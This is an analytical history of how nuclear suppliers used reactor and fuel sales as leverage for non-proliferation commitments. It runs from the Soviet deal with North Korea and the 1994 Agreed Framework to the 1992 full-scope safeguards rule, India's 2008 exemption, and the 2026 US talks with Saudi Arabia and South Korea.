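Accounts differ on how many reactors the Soviet Union promised. A Russian contributor to the Nautilus Institute's *Response to Light Water Reactors at the Six Party Talks* recalls a 1985 agreement for two VVERs, the Soviet type of light-water reactor. Mansourov (1995), who worked at the Soviet embassy in Pyongyang from 1987 to 1989, lists three planned 635-megawatt reactors at Sinpo, on the east coast. Taraba compared the plant's capacity with that of the Cuban plant, which was to have two 440-megawatt reactors. The plan may have grown after 1985, since the site was not yet settled and the first agreement left many details open.

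### Was joining the treaty the price?

Several accounts say or imply that the Soviet Union made joining the treaty a condition for supplying reactors, but they are less independent than they look. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, part of a history that the IAEA published, writes only that the condition was "widely reported". The International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* states that the Soviet Union "apparently" would supply two reactors only if North Korea joined. That account rests partly on news reports from the time, which may be the same ones Fischer had in mind.

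Mansourov writes that North Korea joined "under Soviet pressure". His job gave him a good chance to hear what happened, but he arrived two years later, and he does not say that the reactors were the means of pressure. The CIA analysts discussed the accession seven months after it happened. The released part of their memorandum mentions no Soviet condition, but censors removed much of the text.

Szalontai and Radchenko, however, argue from Taraba's cable that Moscow had agreed to the project, formally or informally, well before December 1985, so North Korea's joining the treaty did not persuade it to agree. They still think that the Soviets pressed North Korea to join, because Moscow could not control its ally and would have faced sharp criticism for selling advanced technology to a country outside the treaty. But the two documents they cite as evidence of this pressure are about other treaties.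 In one, from 1983, Soviet officials said they could cooperate with North Korea in space only if it joined the relevant international agreement. The other records that Bulgaria tried that year to interest North Korea in the 1963 ban on nuclear tests. Officials in Pyongyang replied that there were no grounds for joining while American nuclear weapons remained in South Korea.

The space talks at least show Soviet officials making cooperation depend on joining a treaty. Moscow could also have set a condition after an early agreement on the power plant. In February 1985 the loan, timetable and site were all unsettled, so it could still have withheld its signature. North Korea joined the treaty in December, and the premiers reached their agreement within two weeks. Canada's cabinet did something similar when it decided to sell South Korea a reactor and, a week later, made ratification a condition.

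Moscow therefore probably asked North Korea to join the treaty before it would complete the deal, but nobody has produced a Soviet document containing the demand or a North Korean one recording the reasons for the decision. The evidence is much weaker than the evidence for Canada's condition on the reactor sale to South Korea.

Joining also placed few demands on North Korea at first, since a safeguards agreement was not due for eighteen months. Like Park Chung-hee ten years earlier, the North's leader, Kim Il Sung, may have accepted the treaty because he did not expect it to constrain him. The CIA analysts reported that South Korean officials considered the North a greater threat after it joined, because membership might give it access to technology useful for a weapon.

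### Why the inspectors and the reactors did not come

North Korea's safeguards agreement should have entered into force by June 1987 but did not do so until 10 April 1992. Fischer writes that North Korea tried to set political conditions for the agreement, despite growing criticism at the IAEA and at the treaty's 1990 review conference. Its best-known grievance was the American nuclear weapons in South Korea, which it had already cited in rejecting the test ban. The United States withdrew them in 1991, and North Korea signed the agreement in January 1992.

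The delay also helped North Korea hide its nuclear work. It began building a large reprocessing plant at Yongbyon in about 1987, around the time the agreement was due. Mansourov reports a Russian intelligence assessment that by May 1992 North Korea had decided to give up the military part of its programme and had taken steps to conceal it. If the assessment was right, North Korea let inspectors in only when it thought they would find little.

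More ordinary problems delayed the Soviet reactors. In May 1988 the Hungarian embassy reported on another round of talks in Pyongyang. North Korea wanted the first reactor running by the end of 1993, but the two sides had not yet chosen a site. The Soviets blamed North Korea for this and insisted on international standards for geology and safety. The Russian contributor to the Nautilus Institute recalls that surveyors found few places suitable for a light-water reactor, and that Sinpo was the best of them, though not ideal. He adds that Russia did the survey on credit and was never paid. The Soviet Union was supposed to lend the $2 billion, but it dissolved in December 1991.

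These accounts do not connect the stalled reactors with the missing safeguards agreement. When North Korea missed its deadline in 1987, the Soviet Union had delivered little more than surveys and could still withhold almost everything else. Canada had used the same position to make South Korea cancel a French reprocessing plant. Moscow may have pressed North Korea in private, but the Hungarian report of 1988 describes a disagreement about the site and does not mention safeguards. Perhaps Soviet leaders did not want to risk the friendship they had just repaired, or cared mainly that North Korea had joined the treaty.

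### What the inspectors found

On 4 May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and plants. The list included the 5-megawatt reactor, two much larger reactors under construction, and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was really a reprocessing plant. According to Mansourov, the laboratory building was about 180 metres long and could process 200 tons of used fuel a year. Fischer estimates that the middle-sized reactor, due for completion in 1995, could have produced 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for five to ten warheads.

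North Korea showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated this from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990. The agency's analysis indicated several operations. The waste that North Korea provided did not match the plutonium either, so there was probably more plutonium than it had shown. The inspectors could not tell whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

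American satellite photographs then showed two undeclared buildings of a type used to store nuclear waste, and attempts to disguise them with trees and other camouflage. Samples from the waste might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea refused to let inspectors in, saying the buildings were military. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, a procedure for gaining access to undeclared sites. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

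Testing the fuel in the 5-megawatt reactor could also have shown whether it was the original load, as North Korea claimed. If it was, North Korea could not have removed an earlier load and extracted the plutonium. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel quickly and in a way that made the claim almost impossible to check. The United States proposed sanctions, North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war, and former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June to try to resolve the dispute.

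### The Agreed Framework of 1994

The talks that followed Carter's visit led to a second agreement to exchange reactors for compliance. The United States and North Korea signed this deal, the Agreed Framework, on 21 October 1994. North Korea would get two light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, at an estimated cost of $4 billion. South Korea would pay more than half, and Japan and the United States would pay most of the rest. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), took charge of the project in 1995.

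Unlike the Soviet deal as far as it is known, this one set out when each side had to act. Fischer and the NTI's *US-DPRK Agreed Framework* describe these main steps:

| Stage | North Korea | The United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Stops its reactors and reprocessing plant and lets the IAEA monitor them | Deliver 150,000 tons of fuel oil by October 1995, then 500,000 tons a year until the first new reactor is finished |
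| After a supply contract for the new reactors | Allows routine inspections at its other declared sites | Build the non-nuclear parts of the plant |
| When much of the project is complete | Complies fully with its safeguards agreement and lets the IAEA check its 1992 declaration | Deliver the key nuclear components |
| By the end of the project, planned for 2003 | Finishes dismantling its old reactors and reprocessing plant | Complete both new reactors |

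Critics in the United States objected that North Korea, which had already promised in 1985 to accept inspections, was being rewarded for stopping something it should never have done. They also argued that other countries might break their promises in the hope of a similar offer. Supporters answered that either side could stop carrying out the deal if the other cheated, and that light-water reactors would make North Korea depend on foreign fuel. The critics had no convincing alternative. In Fischer's view, the United States had decided that it could tolerate not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, but not any more production.

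The agreement stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, and inspectors who stayed there confirmed that the plants were idle. By Fischer's figures, the middle-sized reactor alone could have produced at least 280 kilograms of plutonium between 1995 and 2002 if North Korea had finished it on time and kept it running.

The inspections needed to establish North Korea's past nuclear activities never took place. In 1996 North Korea refused to let the IAEA measure the plutonium in the used fuel, and said it would give information about it only when the new reactors were running. In March 1998 it stopped inspectors from taking samples of nuclear waste, citing delays in carrying out the agreement. The United States said it would not complete the reactors until North Korea met its obligations to the IAEA.

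The new reactors also fell far behind schedule. North Korea at first objected to receiving South Korean reactors. In 1998 the United States suspected a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, and the dispute delayed the project again. The main construction phase began only in February 2000, and KEDO now expected to deliver the first key nuclear components in mid-2005.

This schedule made the inspections urgent. In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that it would need three to four years to check North Korea's original declaration. It had to start between mid-2001 and mid-2002 to finish before mid-2005. American officials wanted an early start, but North Korea would not discuss the programme of work. It could point out that the agreement required full compliance only at a later stage, and it also feared that the United States would not finish the reactors.

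Each side had reason to want the other to go first. If North Korea valued the reactors at 100 and the secrecy of its plutonium history at 60, for example, it would reveal that history first only if it saw more than a 60 per cent chance of getting the reactors. The United States did not want to deliver the nuclear parts first because North Korea could then keep them and refuse the inspections.

### Withdrawal from the treaty

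In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea later denied having such a programme. KEDO suspended oil deliveries from December. On 12 December North Korea said it would restart its plants because the oil had stopped. Ten days later it began cutting the IAEA's seals and disabling its cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors to leave.

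On 10 January 2003 North Korea became the first member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to declare that it was no longer bound by it. Other governments have been reluctant to recognise the withdrawal, partly because they would then have to decide whether a country may prepare a weapons programme while a member and then leave. At the 2005 review conference the chair dealt with the question of North Korea's membership by holding its nameplate aside.

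By then suppliers had very little left to withhold. The new reactors were years from completion, oil deliveries had already stopped, and the 5-megawatt reactor ran on North Korean uranium. The International Peace Institute discusses a proposal to require countries that leave the treaty to return the foreign material used in their nuclear programmes, and notes that this rule would do little against a country that had built most of its programme itself. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

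### If inspections had come before deliveries

The Soviet Union could have required a working safeguards agreement, in addition to treaty membership, before it signed the contract or at least before it began construction. In June 1987 the 5-megawatt reactor had been running for less than eighteen months and work on the reprocessing plant had barely begun. Inspectors at that stage could have recorded the first fuel and tracked where it went, which would have answered most of the questions that nobody could answer in 1994.

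North Korea might have refused. With invented numbers again, suppose the Soviet plant was worth 100 and the alternative 30. If joining without inspectors reduced the plant's value by 10, North Korea would be left with 90 and would join. If opening Yongbyon reduced it by 80, North Korea would be left with 20, less than the alternative, and would stay out. Moscow would then have learned early that its ally had something to hide, but North Korea would not have joined the treaty or signed the 1992 safeguards agreement. The IAEA based its demand for a special inspection on that agreement, so North Korea was easier to challenge as a late and reluctant member than it would have been if it had made no commitments.

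The 1994 agreement tied the most important delivery to inspections, but its weakness was that the inspections meant to settle questions about North Korea's past nuclear activities came so late. Smaller steps might have helped. Negotiators could have divided the fuel oil into shipments and tied each one to access to a particular site or record. North Korea would have risked less at each step, and the United States would have learned sooner whether the inspections would happen. The Kumchang-ri dispute shows that small exchanges like these were possible. In March 1999 North Korea agreed to American visits while the United States promised food aid, and inspectors went in that May. They found no reactor or reprocessing plant. But North Korea had learned that it could get aid in return for access to a suspicious site.

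The two largest items, reactor construction and inspection of the waste, were harder to divide into small steps. A partly built reactor produces no electricity, so North Korea would still have received most of what it wanted at the end. Once inspectors had sampled the waste, North Korea could not have taken the information back. Small steps would have delayed that risk, but one side would eventually have had to trust the other with something large.

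More inspections at Yongbyon might not have uncovered an enrichment programme elsewhere, either. The United States learned of the suspected programme from its own intelligence, and North Korea had already announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 1993 rather than open an undeclared site to inspectors.

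## A common suppliers' rule and its exceptions, 1992 to 2026

Iraq, like North Korea, was already a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty when inspectors found that it had been hiding nuclear work. Its large weapons programme, uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War, relied on foreign equipment, including industrial machinery that the nuclear export lists did not cover. In April 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had not met between 1977 and 1991, made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply for all its members.

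Iraq contributed to the full-scope safeguards rule mainly by prompting the suppliers to meet again, at The Hague in March 1991, after which they could revive an old proposal. The rule would not have stopped any sales to Iraq, which had accepted full-scope safeguards long before. Strulak (1993), who chaired the group's 1992 meeting in Warsaw, writes in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that the gap the war exposed was in controls on goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. The group dealt with that gap through separate guidelines and a list of about 65 items.

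*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses British archives to show that France blocked that proposal in the 1970s. In September 1975, British officials believed that four of the seven original members supported full-scope safeguards and that two more would agree if France did. France refused, partly because it considered any link between exports and the NPT discriminatory. The members then stopped meeting, even though they had other matters to discuss, such as Pakistan's purchases of uncontrolled equipment. Strulak blames commercial interest but does not name the holdouts.

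Most of the resistance to the rule had gone by 1992. Strulak dates Japan's adoption of the full-scope safeguards requirement to 1989 and Germany's to 1990. France announced in June 1991 that it would join the treaty, accepted the common rule in Warsaw in 1992 and joined the treaty that August. Exporters also stood to lose less business from the rule than they would have in 1975, because South Africa had joined the treaty and Argentina and Brazil had signed a full-scope safeguards agreement. The main customers still at risk were India, Pakistan and Israel.

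### What the rule requires

The IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992) reproduces the text adopted on 3 April. Under that text, a supplier should not authorise exports of trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state has "brought into force" a safeguards agreement covering all its current and future peaceful nuclear activities.

The common rule was stricter than earlier conditions in two ways. Buyers now needed a working safeguards agreement even if they had joined the treaty, so the rule would have barred North Korea from buying a reactor between 1985 and 1992, when it was a member without one. The agreement also had to cover plants the buyer had not yet built, which the American law of 1978 had not required.

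The rule still did not require treaty membership. NonProArchive's *Page 91 from FCO 177-1350* (2023) shows that Argentina was applying to join the suppliers' group in June 1993, when it had not yet joined the treaty.

The rule had two exceptions. A supplier could sell items essential for the safe operation of an existing plant if the plant was under safeguards. The rule also did not apply to existing agreements and contracts, though the members stressed the importance of making all supplies conform to it. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* gives the cut-off as 3 April 1992, the day of the decision. The members wrote the rule into their guidelines in 1993, but the guidelines are not legally binding, and each government decides for itself whether a sale fits an exception.

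Russia used both exceptions for India. It built two large reactors at Kudankulam under a 1988 agreement. In 2001 it sent fuel to Tarapur, arguing that the station needed it to run safely. Nearly all the other members disagreed but could not stop the shipment. China, which was not yet in the group, had sold fuel for Tarapur in 1995, after France stopped deliveries.

The treaty's members endorsed the suppliers' condition in May 1995, at the New York conference that extended the NPT indefinitely. In principles adopted without a vote, they agreed that new supply arrangements should require full-scope safeguards and a legally binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. That commitment went beyond the Warsaw text, although a state could make it through a regional treaty as well as through the NPT. The endorsement gave suppliers an answer to the complaint, common among developing countries,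 that a cartel had invented the condition. But it did not settle how to read Article III.2. The Zangger Committee, whose rules rest on that article, was still only discussing full-scope safeguards as a condition when it reported to the NPT Review Conference (2005).

By the 1995 conference, 178 states had joined the treaty and roughly a dozen had not. Of those outside, only India, Israel and Pakistan had important nuclear plants closed to inspectors. The rule therefore came after most of the states it might have influenced had already decided whether to join.

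### Why the last holdout matters

One seller that sets no conditions can remove the leverage of many that do. For the invented buyer described earlier, supply is worth 100 and joining the treaty takes away 30, leaving 70. Three other sellers set no conditions and offer reactors worth 85, 80 and 75. A home-built reactor would be worth 40.

| Sellers that still set no condition | Buyer's outside option | Leverage (V − O) | Buyer's decision |
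|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 85 | 15 | Stays out |
| Two | 80 | 20 | Stays out |
| One | 75 | 25 | Stays out |
| None | 40 | 60 | Joins |

The table assumes that the best seller adopts the condition first. The first two sellers to adopt it give up business and change nothing, while the third raises the leverage from 25 to 60. This helps explain why Canada and the United States got so little from Argentina and Brazil while West Germany was willing to sell, and why the German announcement of 1990 mattered more. Holding out is also tempting, because the last unconditional seller gets every customer that refuses the condition.

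A rule shared by all suppliers cannot leave a buyer with less than it can produce itself. India built its own heavy-water reactors and mined its own uranium, so it would still have had a nuclear programme under a complete boycott.

### Fuel as part of Ukraine's payment

Ukraine needed outside fuel much more. It had more than a dozen Soviet-designed power reactors, and Russia made their fuel. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads were also on Ukrainian territory, although Moscow controlled the launch codes. At Warsaw, where Ukraine was an observer, the suppliers appealed to the former Soviet republics to join the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states and accept full-scope safeguards, according to Strulak.

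In a joint statement with the United States and Ukraine on 14 January 1994, Russia promised to deliver fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium to Ukraine within ten months, and Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads for dismantling in the same period. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to help it get started. The warheads contained highly enriched uranium that Russia could dilute and sell, and Ukraine wanted its share of the value. The fuel was partly payment for goods, unlike the reactor that Canada withheld from South Korea.

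Ukraine's parliament wanted security assurances as well as fuel. In November 1994 it approved accession on condition that the nuclear powers provide them. On 5 December, in Budapest, the United States, Britain and Russia signed a memorandum promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, and Ukraine acceded to the treaty the same day. The United States had also promised several hundred million dollars to dismantle the weapons and support the economy.

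It is hard to say how much each part of this package influenced Ukraine's decision. The parliament's condition suggests that security mattered most, and maintaining weapons Ukraine could not launch would have been expensive. But the fuel made agreement easier for a country in economic collapse that had no other ready supplier of the right fuel assemblies. The two sides could also exchange fuel and warheads in batches, which negotiators could not arrange so easily with North Korea's reactors. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia broke its assurances by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

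### India's exemption in 2008

The suppliers made their largest exception for India, which had refused their condition for thirty years. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India. Congress changed American law in 2006, and on 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which then had 45 members and decided by consensus, exempted India from the full-scope rule.

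India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones and to put the civilian plants under IAEA safeguards. Under its plan, 14 of its 22 reactors in operation or under construction would be open to inspectors by 2014. The other eight would stay closed, and India would decide which future reactors to call civilian. It also promised to:

- sign an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access;
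- continue its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests;
- refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not have it;
- bring its export controls into line with the group's;
- support talks on a treaty to end production of material for weapons.

Supporters argued that India would never join the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so insisting on it achieved nothing. They said an exemption would at least bring more reactors under inspection and commit a capable exporter to the suppliers' rules. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, agreed. The Bush administration also wanted a closer partnership with India and argued that the deal would lead to American reactor sales (Arms Control Association, 2026), but no American company had sold India a reactor by 2026.

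Critics replied that inspecting some reactors would not limit India's weapons if others stayed closed to inspectors, and that imported uranium could even help the military programme. For example, if India mined 300 tonnes of uranium a year and its power reactors used 280, 20 tonnes would be left for weapons. Importing 200 tonnes for the inspected reactors would free the same amount of Indian uranium, so India could use up to 220 tonnes of its own for weapons without breaking any promise. India might not want that much, but a shortage of uranium would no longer stop it.

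In 2008 Indian reactors were running well below capacity because domestic mines could not supply enough uranium, which gave suppliers more leverage than they had had in years. They probably could not have made India join the treaty, but they might have persuaded it to stop producing material for weapons, a smaller concession than opening all its nuclear facilities to inspection. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group that wanted tighter terms, such as an automatic end to trade if India tested again. They gave way after India restated its moratorium on testing and the United States pressed them hard.

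The exemption weakened the claim that only members of the treaty, or at least countries open to full inspection, get full nuclear trade. India could now buy reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons and some nuclear plants closed to inspectors. Its outside option had become almost as good as supply with membership, so suppliers had almost nothing left to offer it for joining. Members that had given up the weapons option, such as Brazil and South Africa, could reasonably feel that India had received the same trade for smaller concessions.

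The damage was limited. No member left the treaty to seek the same terms, perhaps because few countries had India's size, its existing weapons or its value to Washington. In 2011 the suppliers also made NPT membership one of their criteria for exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, which came closer to a common membership condition than anything in the 1992 rule. India protested, and in 2016 it applied to join the group. China has led the opposition, arguing that applicants should belong to the treaty.

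### China's reactors in Pakistan

China has supplied reactors to Pakistan, which is also outside the treaty and has no exemption. China agreed to build the first power reactor at Chashma in 1991 and contracted for a second shortly before it joined the suppliers' group in 2004. Other members accepted that both sales could continue because China had agreed to them before joining.

China later agreed to build two more reactors at Chashma, which started up in 2016 and 2017, and two much larger ones near Karachi, which started up in 2021 and 2022. Work on a fifth Chashma reactor began at the end of 2024. Chinese officials have defended the later sales as part of older cooperation with Pakistan. The United States objected that China had not mentioned them when it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

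The wording of the 1992 statement helps China's case because it exempts existing agreements as well as contracts. A contract usually names a particular plant, while a general agreement between governments can cover plants not yet planned. If suppliers may treat every later reactor as part of an old agreement, the exception has no obvious end. But China's reading is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rule, which was to stop new sales to countries with plants closed to inspection.

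The Chinese reactors in Pakistan are under item safeguards, so they provide nuclear electricity without giving Pakistan unsupervised plutonium, but Pakistan does not have to open its military sites in return. India's exemption made it harder for the United States to object to the sales, since it had just persuaded the group to let its own partner do much the same. The United States asked for permission and China did not, but both put a strategic friendship ahead of the common condition.

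### Saudi Arabia and the right to enrich

Saudi Arabia and South Korea both belong to the NPT and have accepted full-scope safeguards. Their disputes with Washington in 2025 and 2026 therefore concern obligations beyond those of membership, mainly whether they may enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. The NPT permits both activities under inspection, but American law gives Washington a say when the two countries use American material or equipment.

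In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing and agreed to an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places with no declared nuclear material and follow up signs of secret work. American officials came to call this precedent the "gold standard", and successive administrations wanted similar terms from Saudi Arabia. According to the Arms Control Association, the talks with Saudi Arabia lasted more than a decade and stalled because the Saudis refused both demands.

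The Trump administration dropped both. The cooperation agreement it announced on 22 July 2026 opens a route to enrichment in several steps:

1. The two countries spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense.
2. If they then agree in writing, enrichment can begin at levels up to 5 per cent uranium-235, enough for ordinary reactor fuel.
3. A second study could lead to a limit of 20 per cent. Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by that point.

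An American company might build and run the plant as a "black box", keeping Saudi staff away from the technology. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia would have to wait ten years before pursuing it alone or with another partner.

For US-Saudi cooperation, a special safeguards agreement replaces the Additional Protocol. It lets IAEA inspectors enter the cooperation sites at 24 hours' notice, but apparently gives them no new right to visit undeclared places elsewhere. This is a serious weakness, because Iraq and North Korea did their most troubling work at undeclared places. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that his country would get a bomb if Iran did.

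The day after the announcement, Trump wrote that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. This condition was unrelated to safeguards and does not appear in the agreement. Washington Examiner's *If the Saudis want a nuclear arsenal* (2026) notes that he also insisted there would be no enrichment on Saudi soil, although the text leaves enrichment possible. The administration sent the agreement to Congress unchanged on 24 August. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December, expected it to take effect later that month but warned that the Congress elected in November, with Democratic majorities in both houses, could obstruct its implementation.

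### What Russian and Chinese competition changes

Saudi Arabia has long said that it could turn to China or Russia if it did not reach a deal with the United States, according to The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*. This is believable for reactors. Russia has become the leading exporter, with plants under construction in Turkey, Egypt and Bangladesh, and often lends buyers the money to build them. Saudi Arabia has invited Russian and Chinese state companies, along with French and South Korean ones, to bid for its first two power reactors. The Trump administration told Congress that competitors had exploited American "inaction and indecision", according to PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*.

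The alternative looks much weaker for enrichment. The Arms Control Association points out that Russia and China also belong to the suppliers' group, whose 2011 criteria call for an Additional Protocol or a comparable regional arrangement before any transfer of enrichment technology. Neither country has supplied Saudi Arabia with that technology. Russia also has a commercial reason to refuse, since it likes to sell fuel for the whole life of the reactors it supplies.

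The administration could therefore have lost a reactor order by insisting on the gold standard, but it had less reason to fear that a rival would provide the enrichment plant. The administration's best defence is that Saudi Arabia might have bought Russian or Chinese reactors and slowly developed enrichment by itself, leaving Washington with no influence over either. The agreement gives the United States a veto for some years and a role inside the programme. Whether that is worth giving up the Additional Protocol depends on how soon the Saudis could have developed enrichment alone, and they have little nuclear industry so far.

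American fuel gives the United States less leverage than it did in the 1970s. By 2026 the country had little commercial enrichment capacity and was spending about $3 billion to rebuild it, partly to replace imports from Russia. A buyer that dislikes American terms can get enriched uranium from Europe or Russia.

Other customers have noticed the Saudi terms. The Emirati agreement lets Abu Dhabi ask to renegotiate if another country in the region gets a better deal. Thomas Countryman, a former American negotiator, told the Korea JoongAng Daily (*Why Seoul may not get the Saudi nuclear exception*) that there had been no exceptions in such agreements for fifty years. This overlooks India, which got an agreement without full-scope safeguards. But Washington has never before offered to transfer enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state, even in a black box.

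### South Korea asks for more freedom

South Korea, with 26 power reactors at home and more abroad, has a stronger commercial case for making fuel than Saudi Arabia. Under its present agreement, it may enrich uranium only to below 20 per cent, and only with written American consent. It also needs consent to reprocess. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026), South Korea wants advance approval so that it would not have to ask each time. Unlike the Saudi proposal, its plan would have South Korea run the plants itself.

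In November 2025 the United States said it supported a process that would lead to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. The two governments held their first talks under that commitment in June 2026. According to Reuters' *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*, South Korea also wants nuclear-powered submarines, which its foreign ministry treats as a separate matter because they are a military use. At the end of October an American official said there were still "a lot of issues" to work through, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*.

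The United States and South Korea now depend on each other. In 1975 South Korea needed foreign reactors and loans. The United States now plans to quadruple its nuclear capacity by 2050 but lacks experienced builders, and a US official has called Korean firms' participation in the expansion "almost mandatory" (Park, 2026). Seoul gains leverage because it could withhold that help, but it still relies on American protection and cannot easily ignore an American refusal.

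American conditions for nuclear cooperation have changed too. Ji (2026) reported in November, in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, that delays in South Korean investment were holding back progress on nuclear cooperation. The investment is part of a wider deal with Trump, and South Korea could pay it in full without accepting any additional inspections.

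## What studies across many countries found

Historians of supply threats usually study a buyer that a supplier threatened, and the cases point in different directions. South Korea ratified the NPT when Canada made it a condition of a reactor sale, while India lost its American fuel and bought French fuel instead. Political scientists have tried to look beyond single cases by comparing most of the world's countries. Some ask why countries join the treaty, and others ask whether members are then less likely to seek a bomb. Suppliers need to know both, because requiring a buyer to join achieves little if membership doesn't make the buyer less likely to seek a bomb.

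### Who joined early and who waited

Way and Sasikumar's *Leaders and Laggards* (2004) considers a wide range of reasons for ratifying. According to O'Mahoney, it examines the combination of a dangerous neighbourhood with a defence pact, and of industrial development with a high need for energy. A country with a lot of industry and little energy would be easy to threaten. But this only shows where a threat might work, not whether any supplier made one.

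Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, compared 157 countries up to 2002, excluding the five nuclear-weapon states. By then 151 of them had ratified, so his results are mostly about how long countries waited. His Cox proportional hazards model estimates how a trait changes the rate of ratification among countries still outside the treaty each year. A long-running military rivalry with another country cut that rate by 41 per cent. If 10 per cent of the outside countries without such a rivalry ratified in a given year, about 6 per cent of those with one would.

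A formal defence guarantee from the United States or the Soviet Union raised a country's rate of joining the NPT by 71 per cent. The exception was the Rio Pact, the defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, whose members joined more slowly than others. Verdier had no ready explanation for this. Latin America had its own treaty against nuclear weapons from 1967, which may have made the NPT seem less urgent.

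The effect of the guarantees need not reflect superpower pressure. Many of them, including NATO's, were much older than the treaty, and a protected country has less use for a bomb, so it gives up less by joining (C is lower) even if nobody presses it. American aid per head, the closest thing in the data to a side payment, hardly mattered. An increase of one standard deviation raised the rate of joining by 4 per cent, and the effect had the expected sign only after Verdier dropped his measure of democracy. His main results are also somewhat fragile. In his first version, neither rivalries nor guarantees had a statistically significant effect, and both became significant only when he accounted for the Rio Pact.

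Richer and larger countries joined the treaty later. Verdier thinks this is because they could more easily afford a bomb. They were also the most likely to want power reactors, which suggests that access to reactors was generally not a strong incentive to join.

Karlas, in *Why and when states adopt commitments on weapons of mass destruction*, extends the comparison to five treaties on such weapons and to the years 1963 to 2018. Like Verdier, he expects an alliance with a major power that supports a treaty to speed up ratification. He also expects countries to follow their neighbours. But in his model, dangerous surroundings speed up ratification, whereas Verdier found that rivalries slowed it. The model includes security and social norms but not supply conditions.

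### What the superpowers would have to offer

Verdier derived his predictions from a model of the treaty as a contract, which shows what a threat to outsiders does and what it costs later. Let z be what a country loses by giving up the bomb when its rival may not, and c the cost of building one. Let d be the penalty for staying out, such as losing reactor fuel. The country joins if it gets a reward a of at least

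a = z − c − d.

If z is 50 and c is 10, a country that faces no penalty needs a reward of 40. With a penalty of 25, it needs only 15. Denying fuel to outsiders therefore saves the treaty's founders money on inducements.

But the country can also join and cheat. In the model, a country caught cheating loses the reward and is punished. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, the reward and punishment must add up to 80 to keep this country from cheating. If the reward is 40, a punishment of 40 is enough. If a threat got the country to join for a reward of 15, the punishment has to be 65, because the country has less to lose by being caught.

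Some countries are so easy to satisfy that the treaty alone is enough to get them to join. Verdier puts Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco in this group, since they ratified quickly and wanted little more than American fuel for research reactors. The superpowers added separate deals for other countries. The countries that were hardest to satisfy, such as India, stayed out and accepted the penalty.

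### The slow years from 1977 to 1991

Verdier tests the effect of supply conditions with a single variable marking the years 1977 to 1991, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet. During those years, countries ratified the treaty at about half the rate they did before and after. He concludes that the suppliers had lost their ability to punish countries that stayed out, so fewer joined.

The dates do not fit this argument very well. Canada adopted its general rule in December 1976 and the United States passed its law in March 1978, so two of the main suppliers were as strict with countries outside the treaty in this period as they ever were. France and West Germany did sell Argentina and Brazil what the North Americans withheld, but that does not explain why small countries with no plans for reactors would have put off joining.

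The recovery after 1991 is hard to attribute to any one cause. In an earlier version of the test, Verdier represented the end of the Cold War with a variable for 1991 to 2002 and found that countries ratified at more than twice the previous rate. He then replaced it with the variable for the suppliers' inactive years. The two variables mark almost the same boundary, so the test cannot separate the effect of a revived suppliers' cartel from that of the Soviet collapse. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil all joined in the 1990s, and in each case a change of government or the end of a conflict explains more than supply does.

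### Bargains and threats

Swango (2014) used diplomatic documents to test the common view that countries gave up the bomb in return for nuclear trade. He reasoned that if they had, the treaty's negotiators would have shared an understanding of this exchange, and he found that they did not. This is a good argument about the 1960s, but it is weaker evidence about what suppliers did with the treaty afterwards. Swango's wider claim, that Washington would not use fuel to coerce anyone into joining, conflicts with the warnings that American officials gave Italy in 1974 and 1975.

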